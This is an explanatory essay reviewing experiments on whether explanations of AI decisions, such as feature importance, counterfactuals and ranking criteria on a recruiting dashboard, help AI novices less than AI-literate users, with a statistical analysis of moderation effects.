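# Whether explanations of AI decisions help novices less than people who know AI

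## Explanations, AI literacy and what moderation means

Explainable AI (XAI) is a field that tries to make the results of AI systems understandable to people. In this field, an explanation is information about why a system gave a particular result or how the system works in general. Engineers were the first audience, and they used explanations to find faults in their own models. Doctors, lenders and recruiters now see explanations too, and most have never built an AI system. Researchers disagree about whether explanations help such people less than they help people who know AI.

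Suppose a recruiter hiring for an accounts department opens a dashboard where software has ranked the applicants. The top applicant has an A grade but a much lower skill match than the applicants below. Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, found a ranking like this in the advertising material of a real screening tool, which gave no reason for the order. The ranking could be sensible, since the software may consider more than skills, or it could be a mistake. A panel showing why the top applicant is first ought to help the recruiter work out which, but some recruiters may be better able to use it than others.

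Recruiters and applicants have good reason to want an explanation. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, a July 2026 investigation of two AI recruitment platforms, found that the same software gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts, with little or no explanation of how it calculated them. But supplying an explanation may not be enough. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists questions to help makers of hiring software comply with the EU's AI Act, including how they verify that users interpret the system's output correctly.

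### What the recruiter might see

Kalff and Simbeck rebuilt the dashboard and tried three different panels on it. With invented contents, they would look roughly like this.

"Important features" is a simple form of feature importance, an explanation that shows which inputs counted most towards a result. The recruiter reads that work experience, a forklift licence and distance from the office counted most for the top applicant. Kalff and Simbeck left out how much each input counted. Fuller versions usually show this with a bar for each input, longer for those that counted more.

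"What if?" is a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have to be different for the result to change. For example, without the forklift licence, the same applicant would have come fourth.

The "Ranking criteria" panel shows model criteria, the general rules or factors the system uses. For example, it might list skills, experience, certificates and location, with experience given the most weight. It shows nothing specific to the top applicant. XAI researchers call an explanation of the whole system global and an explanation of one result local.

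*A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni et al., 2018) sorts explanations by the question a user might have. Feature importance suits a user who wants to know why the system gave this result, and a counterfactual suits one who wants to know how to get a different result. Users who want to know how the system works overall need a global explanation.

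A ranking table has no picture in it, so a heat map needs another example. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed people a photo of a circuit board that an AI system had inspected for defects. Colours over the photo marked how much each area had influenced the verdict, from blue for very little to yellow for a lot, and there was a bright yellow patch around a connector on the left. A heat map is in effect feature importance for images, with patches of the picture in place of table rows. The colours show where the system found something odd, but not what is wrong there. Heat maps also work on text. The same experiment included one over a biography from which a model had predicted a job, and a designer could colour a CV in the same way.

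The remaining common kind of explanation is plain-language text. In *A Co-design Study for Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender System Explanations*, Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev (2023) had ChatGPT summarise the output of a job-matching model in a few paragraphs. In their sample text, the candidate is strongly connected to the role of administrative commissioner, which is connected to assistant, then secretary, and finally the vacancy. The two recruiters they interviewed found such texts useful but repetitive, and still wanted to check the CV themselves. A bar chart of feature importance did not help them understand the match. However, two recruiters is a very small sample, and the chart was hard to interpret because some of its bars stood for other vacancies and candidates, not for skills or experience.

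These panels look simple, but each requires some background knowledge. A recruiter who sees that experience counted most may assume that somebody at the company chose that rule. If the system learned from past hiring decisions, the rule is a pattern in old data, and possibly a bad one. Kalff and Simbeck argue that global explanations require some familiarity with how developers train and evaluate models, while local ones require the user to understand that inputs contribute differently from case to case. Kühl, Meske and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Role of Explainability and AI Literacy in User Compliance*, also note that explanation techniques differ in how much expertise they require. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Better Together?*, regard LIME and SHAP, two standard methods for calculating feature importance, as tools for experts. Still, Mohseni et al. report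 a common belief that local explanations overwhelm novices less than global ones do.

### AI literacy, and what it leaves out

The background knowledge needed to understand these panels is part of AI literacy. *What is AI Literacy?* (Long and Magerko, 2020) defines this as a set of competencies that lets people evaluate AI technologies critically, communicate and collaborate effectively with AI, and use it as a tool online, at home and at work. Long and Magerko drew up 17 competencies from a review of 150 documents. Several apply directly to the recruiter's panel, such as recognising that computers often learn from data and describing how the examples in that data can affect the results. They do not require people to write code, and argue that most people who deal with AI in daily life will never need to program it.

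Mohseni et al. define an AI novice as someone who uses AI products in daily life but has little or no expertise in machine learning, the family of techniques by which systems learn from data. This does not fully match Long and Magerko's definition of AI literacy. A recruiter who drafts every email with a chatbot is practised at using AI as a tool, which is one part of AI literacy, but may have no idea how an AI system ranks applicants. Whether a study counts that recruiter as literate depends on the questions in its literacy scale.

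Domain expertise is knowledge of the task itself, which is separate from AI literacy. An experienced recruiter who knows nothing about machine learning can see at once that a forklift licence should not put anyone at the top of a list for an accounts job. A machine learning engineer who knows nothing about accounts departments might understand the same panel easily and still miss the error.

Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, object to placing users on a single line from novice to expert. They distinguish knowledge of machine learning, knowledge of the data domain, and knowledge of the setting in which people use the system. A doctor and a patient may both act on the same AI diagnosis, but they are likely to need different explanations because the doctor knows medicine. They also warn against separating these kinds of knowledge too sharply, because expertise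 can carry over. They cite research on clinicians who wanted an introduction to AI but already understood, from working with other clinical technology, that a model's output would not be perfect.

Experience with charts fits neither category well. In interviews by Schellingerhout and colleagues, the company representatives came to prefer a graph to the text, unlike the recruiters. *Explainable Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender Systems* (2024) attributes this preference largely to their experience using charts and graphs at work. If such people gained more from a bar chart in a study, researchers could easily mistake the effect of this experience for an effect of AI knowledge.

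### The question as a formula

Studies measure four outcomes. Perceived benefit is how useful, clear or trustworthy users say an explanation makes a system. Objective understanding is how many factual questions about the system or its output they answer correctly. Compliance is how closely they follow the AI's recommendation, whether or not it is right. Appropriate reliance is whether they follow the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

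For any of these outcomes, a researcher can ask whether the effect of the explanation differs with the user's AI literacy. Statisticians call this moderation. They test it by adding an interaction, a term that multiplies the two variables together:

outcome = a + b × explanation + c × literacy + d × (explanation × literacy)

In the simplest case, "explanation" is 1 for users who see one and 0 for users who don't, and "literacy" is 1 for AI-literate users and 0 for novices. Then a is the average score of novices without an explanation, and the other three letters have these meanings:

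- b is what the explanation adds for novices.
- c is the head start of literate users, meaning how much higher they score than novices when nobody has an explanation.
- d is how much more the explanation adds for literate users than for novices. Their whole gain is therefore b + d.

Now imagine a quiz of ten factual questions about the recruiter's dashboard. All the scores in this table are invented.

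| Average score out of 10 (invented) | No explanation | With explanation, if both groups gain equally | With explanation, if literate users gain more |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI novices | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| AI-literate users | 6 | 7 | 9 |

If both groups gain equally, a = 4, b = 1 and c = 2. The literate users' gain minus the novices' gain gives d, which is (7 − 6) − (5 − 4) = 0. Literate users score two points higher with or without the explanation, and the explanation adds one point for both groups. A researcher who tested only people with the explanation would see 7 against 5 and might conclude that novices benefit less from it. That would be wrong, because the same two-point gap exists without the explanation.

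If the 7 becomes a 9 and the other numbers stay the same, d = (9 − 6) − (5 − 4) = 2. The explanation now adds three points for literate users and one for novices, which is what people mean when they say explanations help novices less.

A positive d can also occur when the explanation worsens novices' understanding. If, in the equal-gains example, the novices' score with the explanation is 3 instead of 5 and the literate users' score is still 7, d is again 2 but b is −1, which means novices understand less with the explanation than without it. Anyone deciding whether to show novices an explanation should therefore look at b as well as d.

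Many studies record literacy or experience in more than two steps. The formula stays the same, and d becomes the change in the explanation's effect for each step up the scale. For example, Truss and colleagues had 128 participants rate charts and heat maps from AI systems on five-point scales, with and without a plain-language text written by an AI model. The text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points on average. Each step up in how often participants used XAI tools reduced that gain by 0.156 points, so d was negative and the less experienced gained more. For trust, each step up in everyday use of AI added 0.189 points to the gain, so d was positive.

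These tests were exploratory, and the measure of XAI experience looks unreliable. About 59% of participants, recruited through a general online panel, reported using XAI tools at least weekly. That seems far too many unless some of them took "XAI tools" to mean AI in general. Still, the example suggests that the sign of d can depend on how a study defines knowledge of AI.

Researchers cannot conclude from d alone that AI literacy causes the extra gain, because they can randomly assign explanations but not prior knowledge of AI. Literate users may also be younger, better educated or fonder of puzzles, and any of those differences could produce the gain.

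In these terms, the claim that explanations help novices less is the claim that d is above zero, on an outcome where a higher score is a real benefit. Four views compete over it:

- Explanations need prior knowledge of AI, as Kalff and Simbeck suggest, so d is positive.
- Novices gain the most, because they have the most to learn, so d is negative.
- Novices and experts both misread explanations but in different ways, so a d near zero may conceal two different sets of mistakes.
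- Some other trait matters more, such as domain expertise or need for cognition (the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking), so d should shrink once a study takes that trait into account.

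## The view that explanations need prior knowledge of AI

People who hold this view think of an explanation as a message in a technical vocabulary. Readers who do not know the vocabulary cannot decode the message, so it does them little good even if it is true. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An explanation describes an AI system in technical terms.
2. Decoding it takes concepts such as feature (one of the inputs a system uses), weight (how strongly that input counts) and probability.
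3. AI novices lack these concepts.
4. Therefore, novices gain little from explanations.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) strongly defend the second premise in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*. They argue that explanations often do not mean what a reader would naturally assume, so interpreting them correctly requires expert knowledge. Kühl and colleagues reached the conclusion from an experiment on guessing ages. They wrote that users with low AI literacy appear not to know what to do with the explanations they get.

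Even if all four steps are right, they show only that b, the gain for novices, is small. d is positive only if people who know AI can decode the message and gain more from it than novices do.

### What a correct reading takes

Günther and colleagues imagine a doctor using a model that predicts heart disease. The patient is 43, and the feature-importance method SHAP gives age a value of −0.22. To read this number, the doctor has to know what it is relative to. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction over many patients and splits the rest among the inputs:

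prediction = average prediction + contribution of age + contribution of blood pressure + …

So SHAP credits this patient's age with lowering the score by 0.22 from a baseline that the bar itself does not show.

Suppose the doctor also sees that age has a SHAP value of about zero for 53-year-old patients. This patient's predicted risk may be lower at 53, even though the values seem to imply that it would be higher. This can happen because SHAP calculates the contribution of age partly from this patient's data and partly from everyone else's.

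A made-up model with two inputs, age and chest pain during exercise, shows how the SHAP value for age can rise when the predicted risk falls. Being 53 instead of 43 raises the predicted risk by 0.40 for the 80% of patients without chest pain and lowers it by 0.10 for the 20% who have it. The average effect over all patients is 0.8 × 0.40 − 0.2 × 0.10 = +0.30. With two inputs, the common version of SHAP adds half of this average effect to half of the effect for patients with the same chest pain status. For a patient with chest pain, the value for age therefore changes by 0.15 − 0.05 = +0.10, although the predicted risk falls by 0.10. The remaining −0.20 appears in the bar for chest pain, even though that input has not changed.

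The doctor's reading is safe only if the model is additive, meaning that the effect of each input doesn't depend on the others. Günther and colleagues think it is unrealistic to expect a whole model to be additive, though it may be approximately so among similar patients.

Counterfactuals are a problem for the first premise because they need hardly any technical terms. In another example from Günther and colleagues, a bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account. The bank suggests that she raise the balance to $14,000. If she plans to earn $5,000 more a year and save it for two years, she is assuming that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and has a higher income. She is probably also assuming that a balance of $15,000 would be at least as good as $14,000. Only some models satisfy these assumptions. She understands every word of the bank's advice,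 but may not know that a model trained on data can behave so oddly.

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested a related mistake, treating a model's inputs as causes in the real world. They asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. Some learned only that an AI system predicted he earned less than £30,000. Others also read counterfactuals, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had rented a penthouse. Those who read the counterfactuals were more willing to recommend such steps, although they did not rate the factors as better predictors of salary.

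The result held up in a second experiment with 271 people, in which a short note that AI systems learn correlations, not causes, brought the recommendations down to about the level of people who had seen only the prediction. This is good evidence for a version of the second premise, because one fact about how AI learns changed how people used a plain sentence. But Tešić and Hahn asked about familiarity with AI only to check that their groups were similar, so the experiments do not show whether people who already knew more about AI avoided the mistake.

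Probability charts do require some statistics. Kühl and colleagues used one with a bar for each of the 40 most probable ages of a person in a photograph, and the scale in their example stops at 10%. The system divides 100% among 101 possible ages and often gives neighbouring ages similar probabilities. If five neighbouring bars stood at 8% each, that five-year range would have a combined probability of 40%. A reader who doesn't add up the bars could easily conclude that the system is at least 90% likely to be wrong. Readers also need to know that the percentages are the system's own scores, rescaled to total 100%, and not a record of how often it has been right.

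### Whether novices lack this knowledge

Three studies report that people had difficulty with SHAP, but this doesn't show that knowing about AI makes it easier to understand. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require from explanations under the EU's data protection law, one participant called a SHAP plot "too difficult for me", though another thought such plots did make the model understandable. Participants in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) found it counterintuitive that red marked positive contributions, and very few found the baseline useful, although the other numbers make little sense without it. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) found that SHAP was harder to understand in cases where the model was close to deciding the other way, which are often the cases where people most want an explanation.

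*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) tests the third premise more directly. The study recruited 200 people in the UK, 79% of whom reported no or negligible knowledge of machine learning. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation, each with a short description, for a model that predicted the risk of disease. The models were simple enough for the explanations to be exactly right, so any mistakes were the participants' own.

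For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it settled and one that it did not, answering "true", "false" or "cannot infer". For the feature-importance chart, the settled statement might be that the model uses all seven health measurements and relies most on glucose. About 68% answered this kind of question correctly, compared with 53% for the counterfactual. Guessing would give 33%. So most people in a largely novice group could read a labelled bar chart, and the third premise is too strong, at least for simple charts.

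They did much worse on what the explanations left out. The feature-importance chart shows how much a measurement affects the prediction but not in which direction, so nobody can infer from it that a higher body mass index raises the predicted risk. Only 39% recognised the limits of the counterfactual, and significantly fewer recognised those of the chart. For the chart, people who got the second question wrong were also more confident than people who got it right. The missing knowledge seems to be less about vocabulary than about what an explanation does not cover, which the doctor and the loan applicant also needed to know.

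Xuan and colleagues found that better-educated participants scored higher, but found no significant effect of self-rated knowledge of machine learning. This is weak evidence against the view that explanations need prior knowledge of AI, since only seven of the 200 participants reported moderate knowledge and none reported more. All participants also saw the explanations, so the scores measure how well they read them, not how much they gained from having them.

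Graph literacy did not help either, as people with more of it did slightly worse on the questions that the explanations answered. *Model Literacy* (2026) points out that chart-reading tests may miss the knowledge a reader needs about the model behind a chart. That could explain why graph literacy did not help, but not why it was associated with lower scores.

Truss and colleagues found that less experienced users gained more from AI-written text, in both trust and perceived understanding. This does not necessarily contradict the view, because the text explained charts and heat maps that everyone could already see. If charts require prior knowledge and text supplies it, the people with the least knowledge should gain the most from the text.

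A bigger problem is that knowledge of AI does not supply the missing information. As Günther and colleagues stress, someone given a counterfactual cannot tell from it whether the bank's model behaves sensibly for similar applications. A machine learning engineer who applied for the same loan could not tell either. She would know to ask, and might avoid a bad savings plan, but this is a narrower advantage than understanding an explanation that novices cannot. People who consider themselves AI-literate also do not always understand explanations better. In Kalff and Simbeck's experiment, HR managers with high AI literacy were more likely to feel that explanations helped, but showed lower objective understanding.

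### The age-guessing experiment

Kühl and colleagues recruited 562 people online and excluded one who failed the attention checks. The participants were 26 years old on average, and 44% were students. They rated their own AI skills and use of AI on five-point scales, and the researchers added the two ratings to measure AI literacy.

Everyone first guessed the ages of five people from photographs without help. For the next five photographs they also saw the estimate of an AI system, which was wrong by about three years on average. The 120 people in the control group stopped there. The rest guessed five more ages with both the AI's estimate and an explanation. For 220 of them this was the probability chart, and for 221 it was an overlay on the photograph made with LIME. Green areas had counted towards the system's estimate and red areas against it. (This also takes some care to read. A green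 forehead does not mean that the forehead looked old, only that it pushed the system towards the age it gave, whether that was 20 or 60.)

The measure of compliance was the average gap between the user's guesses and the AI's estimates:

average gap = sum of |user's guess − AI's estimate| ÷ number of photographs

If a user's five guesses differ from the AI's estimates by 3, 0, 2, 4 and 1 years, the average gap is 10 ÷ 5 = 2 years. A smaller gap means higher compliance.

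Compliance rose with both explanations and was higher than in the control group. Kühl and colleagues attribute this to the explanations, but the explanations always came last, after participants had practised with the AI's estimates. The control group had no third round, so the experiment cannot show how much practice alone would have raised compliance.

To include AI literacy, they fitted a structural equation model, which estimates several regressions together. It also included each user's "mental model", measured by agreement with statements about the system's goal, task and process. The estimates are in standard deviations, so +0.27 means users one standard deviation higher in literacy scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on the mental model.

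| Path | Estimate |
|---|---|
| AI literacy to mental model | +0.27 |
| Mental model to compliance | +0.20 |
| AI literacy to compliance, directly | −0.19 |
| Overlay instead of chart, to compliance | −0.12 |

Literacy therefore has two opposite associations with compliance. The indirect one, through the mental model, is positive (0.27 × 0.20 = +0.05), and the direct one is negative (−0.19). Together they come to about −0.14, so more literate users followed the AI less overall. Kühl and colleagues suggest that these users know AI systems make mistakes and trust their own judgement more, which is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The mental-model score is a set of ratings, so a high score does not show that a user's picture of the system was accurate.

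Kühl and colleagues split the participants into two groups to test whether explanations help novices less, which none of these paths shows. The low-literacy group had 228 people, who rated both their skills and their use of AI at 2 or below. The other 333 formed the high-literacy group. The type of explanation had a significant effect on compliance in the high-literacy group but not in the low-literacy group. They concluded from this that explanations do not affect the compliance of users with low AI literacy.

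This goes further than the test. The model coded the chart as 0 and the overlay as 1, so it compared one explanation with the other and neither of them with no explanation. The following invented results would produce the same pattern:

| Average gap from the AI, in years (invented) | AI's estimate only | With chart | With overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low AI literacy | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| High AI literacy | 5 | 3 | 4 |

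In this example, both types of explanation move low-literacy users' guesses two years closer to the AI's estimate, so the type makes no difference to them. On average, though, explanations change their compliance more than that of high-literacy users. The real results may be very different, but the reported test cannot rule this pattern out. Everyone who saw an explanation had also guessed ages with the AI's estimate alone, so Kühl and colleagues could have compared the change between the two rounds in each literacy group, but they report it only for all users of each explanation combined.

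The split has other weaknesses. A significant result in one group but not the other does not show that the groups differ. The two groups together also include all 561 people in the experiment, 120 of whom never saw an explanation, so the comparison of chart and overlay must rest on fewer people than the group sizes suggest.

Even a sound test of compliance would not show who benefited. Suppose the AI estimates 30, the person is really 38, and the user guesses 36. This user complies less than someone who copies the AI, but is much closer to the truth. Kühl and colleagues do not report how close the guesses were to the real ages, although their photographs came with that information. So the lower compliance of AI-literate users could reflect good judgement or misplaced confidence. Low-literacy users showed no detectable difference in compliance between a chart and an overlay, but this does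 not show that both were useless to them.

### Who explanation methods serve

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) make a broader form of the argument in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper with nearly fifty authors. They note that DARPA, the US defence research agency whose 2016 programme did much to establish the field, meant explanations for the people who use AI systems. But they argue that the methods have mostly helped developers find faults in models. They add that explanations fail the people who need them most, such as children and people with little education or low digital literacy.

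Afroogh and colleagues also argue that simpler explanations will not solve the problem, because an explanation that is faithful to a complex model is too complex for most users, while one that users can follow leaves out or misrepresents what the model does. They acknowledge that this applies only to complex models. Unfaithful explanations also cannot be the whole problem, because participants in Xuan and colleagues' study misread explanations that were exactly right.

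Afroogh and colleagues ran no experiment, so their claim about who benefits depends on the works they cite. To support the claim that explanations help developers, they cite a retrospective on the DARPA programme, a literature review written for it, a technical paper on exposing image classifiers that rely on irrelevant clues, and a paper on explanations in security operations centres. To support the claim that explanations fail to help non-specialists, they cite mainly literature reviews, along with an experiment on how people understand explanations and a paper on showing users the sources behind a language model's answers. They do not report that any of these works compared novices and AI experts using the same explanation for the same task. Directly after the claim about developers, they also write that existing methods serve none of the groups well, including developers.

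Developers may well have got more out of these methods than loan applicants, but this would not show that AI literacy makes the difference. A developer who sees a model relying on the wrong input can retrain it, whereas an applicant can at most complain. The developer is also looking for faults, while the applicant wants to know whether the decision was fair or how to change it.

Some of the paper's own examples have little to do with knowledge of AI. In one, a radiologist has found a lesion on a mammogram and has to decide whether to order a biopsy. A good heat map highlights the lesion she has already found. A course in machine learning might help her understand how the system produced the map, but she still couldn't tell from the map whether to order the biopsy.

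## The experiment on 410 HR managers with low, medium and high AI literacy

The most direct evidence that explanations help novices less comes from Kalff and Simbeck's experiment with the recruiting dashboard. They gave people with different levels of AI literacy the same task and the same explanations, and measured perceived benefit and objective understanding with and without an explanation. All participants worked in human resources (HR), so their domain expertise probably varied less than it would in a general sample.

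The experiment was part of a project at HTW Berlin, a German university of applied sciences, to make AI more transparent through the interfaces of HR software. According to the project's description, *Standards for Transparent AI (TranKI)*, users often need to understand a system's results well enough to accept or correct them. They don't need to follow in detail how the system reaches those results, which takes even experts a long time. An explanation can give recruiters enough understanding to accept or correct results without teaching them machine learning, so novices should have had a fair chance of benefiting.

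### The managers and their AI literacy

Kalff and Simbeck piloted their survey on 15 people and ran it in February 2025 through a certified sampling provider. Of the 427 HR managers in Germany who responded, they excluded 17 for implausible answers, leaving 410. *AI-Augmented Human Resource Management?* (Kalff and Simbeck, 2026) describes how the same people used AI at work. Over 20% reported that their department had no AI tools, while 183 used such tools informally, whatever their employer provided or allowed. Automated candidate screening was among the most common uses, so some of them had probably worked with a dashboard like the one in the experiment.

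The measure of AI literacy came from a questionnaire called SNAIL. Laupichler, Aster and colleagues (2023), in *Development of the "Scale for the assessment of non-experts' AI literacy"*, designed it for people with no formal education in AI or computer science. Its 31 statements cover three areas. Kalff and Simbeck chose five statements from each area that suited HR work, and the managers rated how well each one described them. All of them begin with "I can", for example:

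- Technical understanding: "explain how machine learning works at a general level"
- Critical appraisal: "name weaknesses of artificial intelligence"
- Practical application: "tell if the technologies I use are supported by artificial intelligence"

The managers rated themselves highest on critical appraisal and lowest on technical understanding. These ratings are self-assessments, not test results.

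Kalff and Simbeck then cut the range of possible scores into three equal intervals, which gave them groups of unequal size. Their reported scores fit ratings from 1 to 5, and converted back to that scale the group averages are roughly these:

| AI literacy | Managers | Average self-rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 91 | 1.6 |
| Medium | 185 | 3.1 |
| High | 134 | 4.2 |

The low group describe themselves as novices. The high group are mostly HR managers who think they know a fair amount about AI, not AI engineers. The experiment therefore compares novices with confident non-experts, and machine learning specialists might have answered quite differently.

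### What they saw and what they answered

All the managers first judged a plain dashboard that ranked three applicants, M. Muster, N. Tranh and O. Çelebi, and showed how well each one's skills matched the job. They then judged a second version with one added panel. Kalff and Simbeck assigned the panels at random: 136 managers saw "Important features", 138 saw "What if?" and 136 saw "Ranking criteria". The first two panels had a separate entry for each applicant:

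| Applicant | "Important features" | "What if?" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. M. Muster | Expected salary, work experience | Lower rank if expected salary is above €49,000 |
| 2. N. Tranh | Qualification, skills, training on the job | Higher rank if expected salary is below €53,000 |
| 3. O. Çelebi | Expected salary | First place with five more years of experience |

The "Ranking criteria" panel had a single list for everyone: more than five years of experience, an expected salary below €50,000, and additional qualifications.

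These panels are much simpler than a SHAP plot. They have no bars, baselines or probabilities, and any recruiter knows what an expected salary is. If novices did badly with them, technical vocabulary is unlikely to be the main reason. But the panels omit a lot of information. Expected salary was important for both the first and the last applicant, but "Important features" does not show whether it helped or hurt either of them. The list of criteria gives no weights and does not show which applicants meet which criterion.

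After seeing each dashboard, the managers rated how trustworthy, transparent, comprehensible and useful it was, and how well they could act on the information. Perceived benefit is the average of these five ratings.

For objective understanding, the managers judged five factual statements, such as "The person in second place has more suitable skills". They could answer "yes", "no" or "you can't tell", and the last answer was correct when the dashboard did not settle the matter. Each correct answer earned a point. Someone who guessed every time would score

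5 × 1/3 ≈ 1.67 points.

No group averaged more than 3.35 points on either dashboard, and most averaged between 2 and 3. So a typical manager got only about one more answer right than they would have by guessing, even on the plain dashboard.

Part of the difficulty may lie in the statements. Another statement was "The data foundation is known." Neither the plain dashboard nor any of the panels gives the source of the system's data. A careful reader could answer "no" because she hasn't been told what the data are, or "you can't tell" because someone else may know, but only one of these answers can earn the point.

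### Who felt helped

Across all literacy levels, each panel raised perceived benefit a little. The average rating rose from about 3.10 to 3.31 with important features, from 2.81 to 3.10 with counterfactuals, and from 2.85 to 3.11 with ranking criteria. All three increases were statistically significant.

Kalff and Simbeck then tested each literacy group separately. Each p-value in the table is, roughly, the probability of seeing a change this large if the panel made no difference. Researchers usually call a change significant if p is below .05.

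| Rise in perceived benefit | Low AI literacy | Medium AI literacy | High AI literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 0.2–0.3 (p = .09) | 0.3 (p = .0055) | 0.3–0.4 (p = .012) |
| Counterfactuals | 0.2–0.3 (p = .14) | 0.4 (p = .0026) | 0.3–0.4 (p = .042) |
| Ranking criteria | 0.2–0.3 (p = .75) | 0.5 (p < .001) | 0.3–0.4 (p = .017) |

The medium and high literacy groups felt significantly better informed with every panel, but no panel made the low literacy group feel significantly better informed. Kalff and Simbeck conclude that users need some prior knowledge before an explanation improves their view of a dashboard, and that explanations do not make up for low AI literacy.

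The contrast between the groups is less sharp than it seems, because the low group's ratings also rose, by not much less than the high group's. The low group had 91 people across three panels, so only about 30 novices saw each panel, compared with about 60 managers of medium literacy. A rise of 0.2 or 0.3 points is harder to tell from chance in 30 people than in 60. Kalff and Simbeck also did not test whether the gains differed between groups.

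The result for ranking criteria looks odd, because a p-value of .75 usually goes with almost no change, and the reported rises in the three groups are too large to average 0.26, the reported overall rise. The novices' real gain from that panel may have been close to zero. If so, the ranking criteria are the best evidence in the experiment that novices felt less benefit, since the medium group liked that panel more than any other.

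### Who understood more

The results for objective understanding are very different:

| Explanation | AI literacy | Without explanation | With explanation | p | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | Low | 2.70 | 2.48 | .41 | No |
| Important features | Medium | 2.75 | 2.95 | .33 | No |
| Important features | High | 1.98 | 3.35 | < .001 | Yes, better |
| Counterfactuals | Low | 2.93 | 2.36 | .031 | Yes, worse |
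| Counterfactuals | Medium | 2.59 | 2.32 | .11 | No |
| Counterfactuals | High | 2.29 | 2.55 | .18 | No |
| Ranking criteria | Low | 2.73 | 2.17 | .03 | Yes, worse |
| Ranking criteria | Medium | 2.68 | 2.20 | .004 | Yes, worse |
| Ranking criteria | High | 2.48 | 2.04 | .007 | Yes, worse |

Showing important features to managers with high AI literacy was the only one of the nine combinations that produced a significant improvement. Ranking criteria made every group significantly worse, by about half a point. Counterfactuals made the low-literacy group significantly worse and had no clear effect on the others.

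Novices scored lower with each of the three panels than without them, although the drop with important features is small enough to be chance. In the formula for moderation, b (what the explanation adds for novices) is therefore negative for all three. Taken at face value, none of these explanations helped novices and two harmed their performance, which is a stronger claim than the usual one that explanations help novices less.

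The managers also sometimes felt more helped without understanding more. The medium group gave ranking criteria their largest increase in perceived benefit, half a point, but answered about half a question fewer correctly. The medium and high groups both felt significantly better informed with all three panels, but across these six combinations of group and panel, understanding rose significantly in only one and fell significantly in two.

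In the interviews for their 2026 paper, Kalff and Simbeck found that HR professionals often wanted AI to make recommendations while people kept the final decision. This arrangement gives little protection against bad recommendations if the manager misreads them but feels well informed.

### How solid the drops in understanding are

The plain dashboard always came first, and no group saw it twice. Practice alone could therefore have changed the results, as in Kühl and colleagues' experiment, and so could boredom, if some managers rushed through the second round. Truss and colleagues addressed this problem by randomising whether participants saw their charts with or without the added text first.

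Novices' scores fell with every panel, so boredom could explain some of the loss. It cannot easily explain the differences between panels, because all three were shown in the second round. In each literacy group, managers who saw important features scored higher in that round than those who saw ranking criteria. I therefore trust the ranking of the panels more than the size of any one drop.

Even if none of the panels had any effect, nine independent tests would produce at least one "significant" result about 37% of the time (1 − 0.95⁹). Kalff and Simbeck do not mention correcting for this. Under Holm's method, a standard correction, the high group's gain with important features and the medium group's loss with ranking criteria remain significant. The high group's loss with ranking criteria is borderline, and the novices' two losses are no longer significant. So there is better evidence that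 ranking criteria confuse people in general, given the similar drops in all three groups, than that explanations harm novices in particular.

### The high group's odd starting score

Kalff and Simbeck point out a problem with the one clear success. The highly literate managers who later saw important features scored only 1.98 on the plain dashboard, which was not far above guessing and the lowest starting score of all nine groups. The other two highly literate groups started at 2.29 and 2.48. All three should have started at about the same level, because managers were assigned at random and had all seen the same dashboard. Kalff and Simbeck call the results "astonishing" and warn of a possible systematic bias, but add that such gaps can also arise by chance.

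The researchers checked the random assignment and found no significant differences between the people assigned to the three panels in AI literacy (p = .73) or in starting scores for objective understanding (p = .54). But the second comparison averages the scores of everyone assigned to each panel, which could easily hide a low starting score among the highly literate third.

Suppose these managers were just unlucky in the first round. Their luck would probably have been more ordinary in the second, and their score would have risen even without an explanation. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A rough correction is to replace their starting score with the average of the other two highly literate groups:

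- Reported gain: 3.35 − 1.98 = 1.37 points
- Gain from the more typical start: 3.35 − 2.39 = 0.96 points

An unlucky starting score could therefore account for about 0.4 points of the gain. The remaining gain is still by far the largest in the experiment, and 3.35 is the highest score any group reached, so the finding probably isn't just due to the starting score. But it comes from roughly 45 people and needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it much.

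The high-literacy group scored lowest of the three groups on the plain dashboard, whichever panel was added later. Kalff and Simbeck state that higher AI literacy goes with lower objective understanding. This is true of the scores on the plain dashboard and with ranking criteria, but the high group scored highest with the other two panels. With counterfactuals, for instance, novices went from leading the high group by 0.64 points to trailing it by 0.19, mostly because their own scores fell.

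### How Kalff and Simbeck interpret the results

Kalff and Simbeck argue that no single explanation suits everyone, and that designers should match the format to the user's expertise and avoid too much detail. They also warn against showing several explanations at once to cover every level of literacy, because this could make the dashboard even harder to read.

The experiment supports the first half of this advice better than the second. Managers with high AI literacy did well with the important features panel, so designers have a reason to show it to them. But novices scored best on the plain dashboard, which had no explanations. The results rule out three ways of explaining AI decisions to novices but don't suggest a better one.

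Kalff and Simbeck blame the failure of ranking criteria on detail that overwhelmed users. That is hard to reconcile with the panel itself, which had three short lines, while important features had six entries and did better. Managers may instead have inferred things from the criteria that the dashboard did not establish. A manager who reads that more than five years of experience is a criterion may conclude that top-ranked Muster has more than five years. But Muster could have come first by meeting the other two criteria. This would fit Xuan and colleagues' finding that people struggle most with what an explanation leaves out.

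They suggest that counterfactuals are more demanding because the reader has to reason about a hypothetical case instead of reading a direct reason. The quiz may also have been a poor test of this panel, since both of the statements quoted in the paper are about the current ranking, not how to change it. Çelebi would find it useful to know that five more years of experience would lead to first place, even if this did nothing for a recruiter's score.

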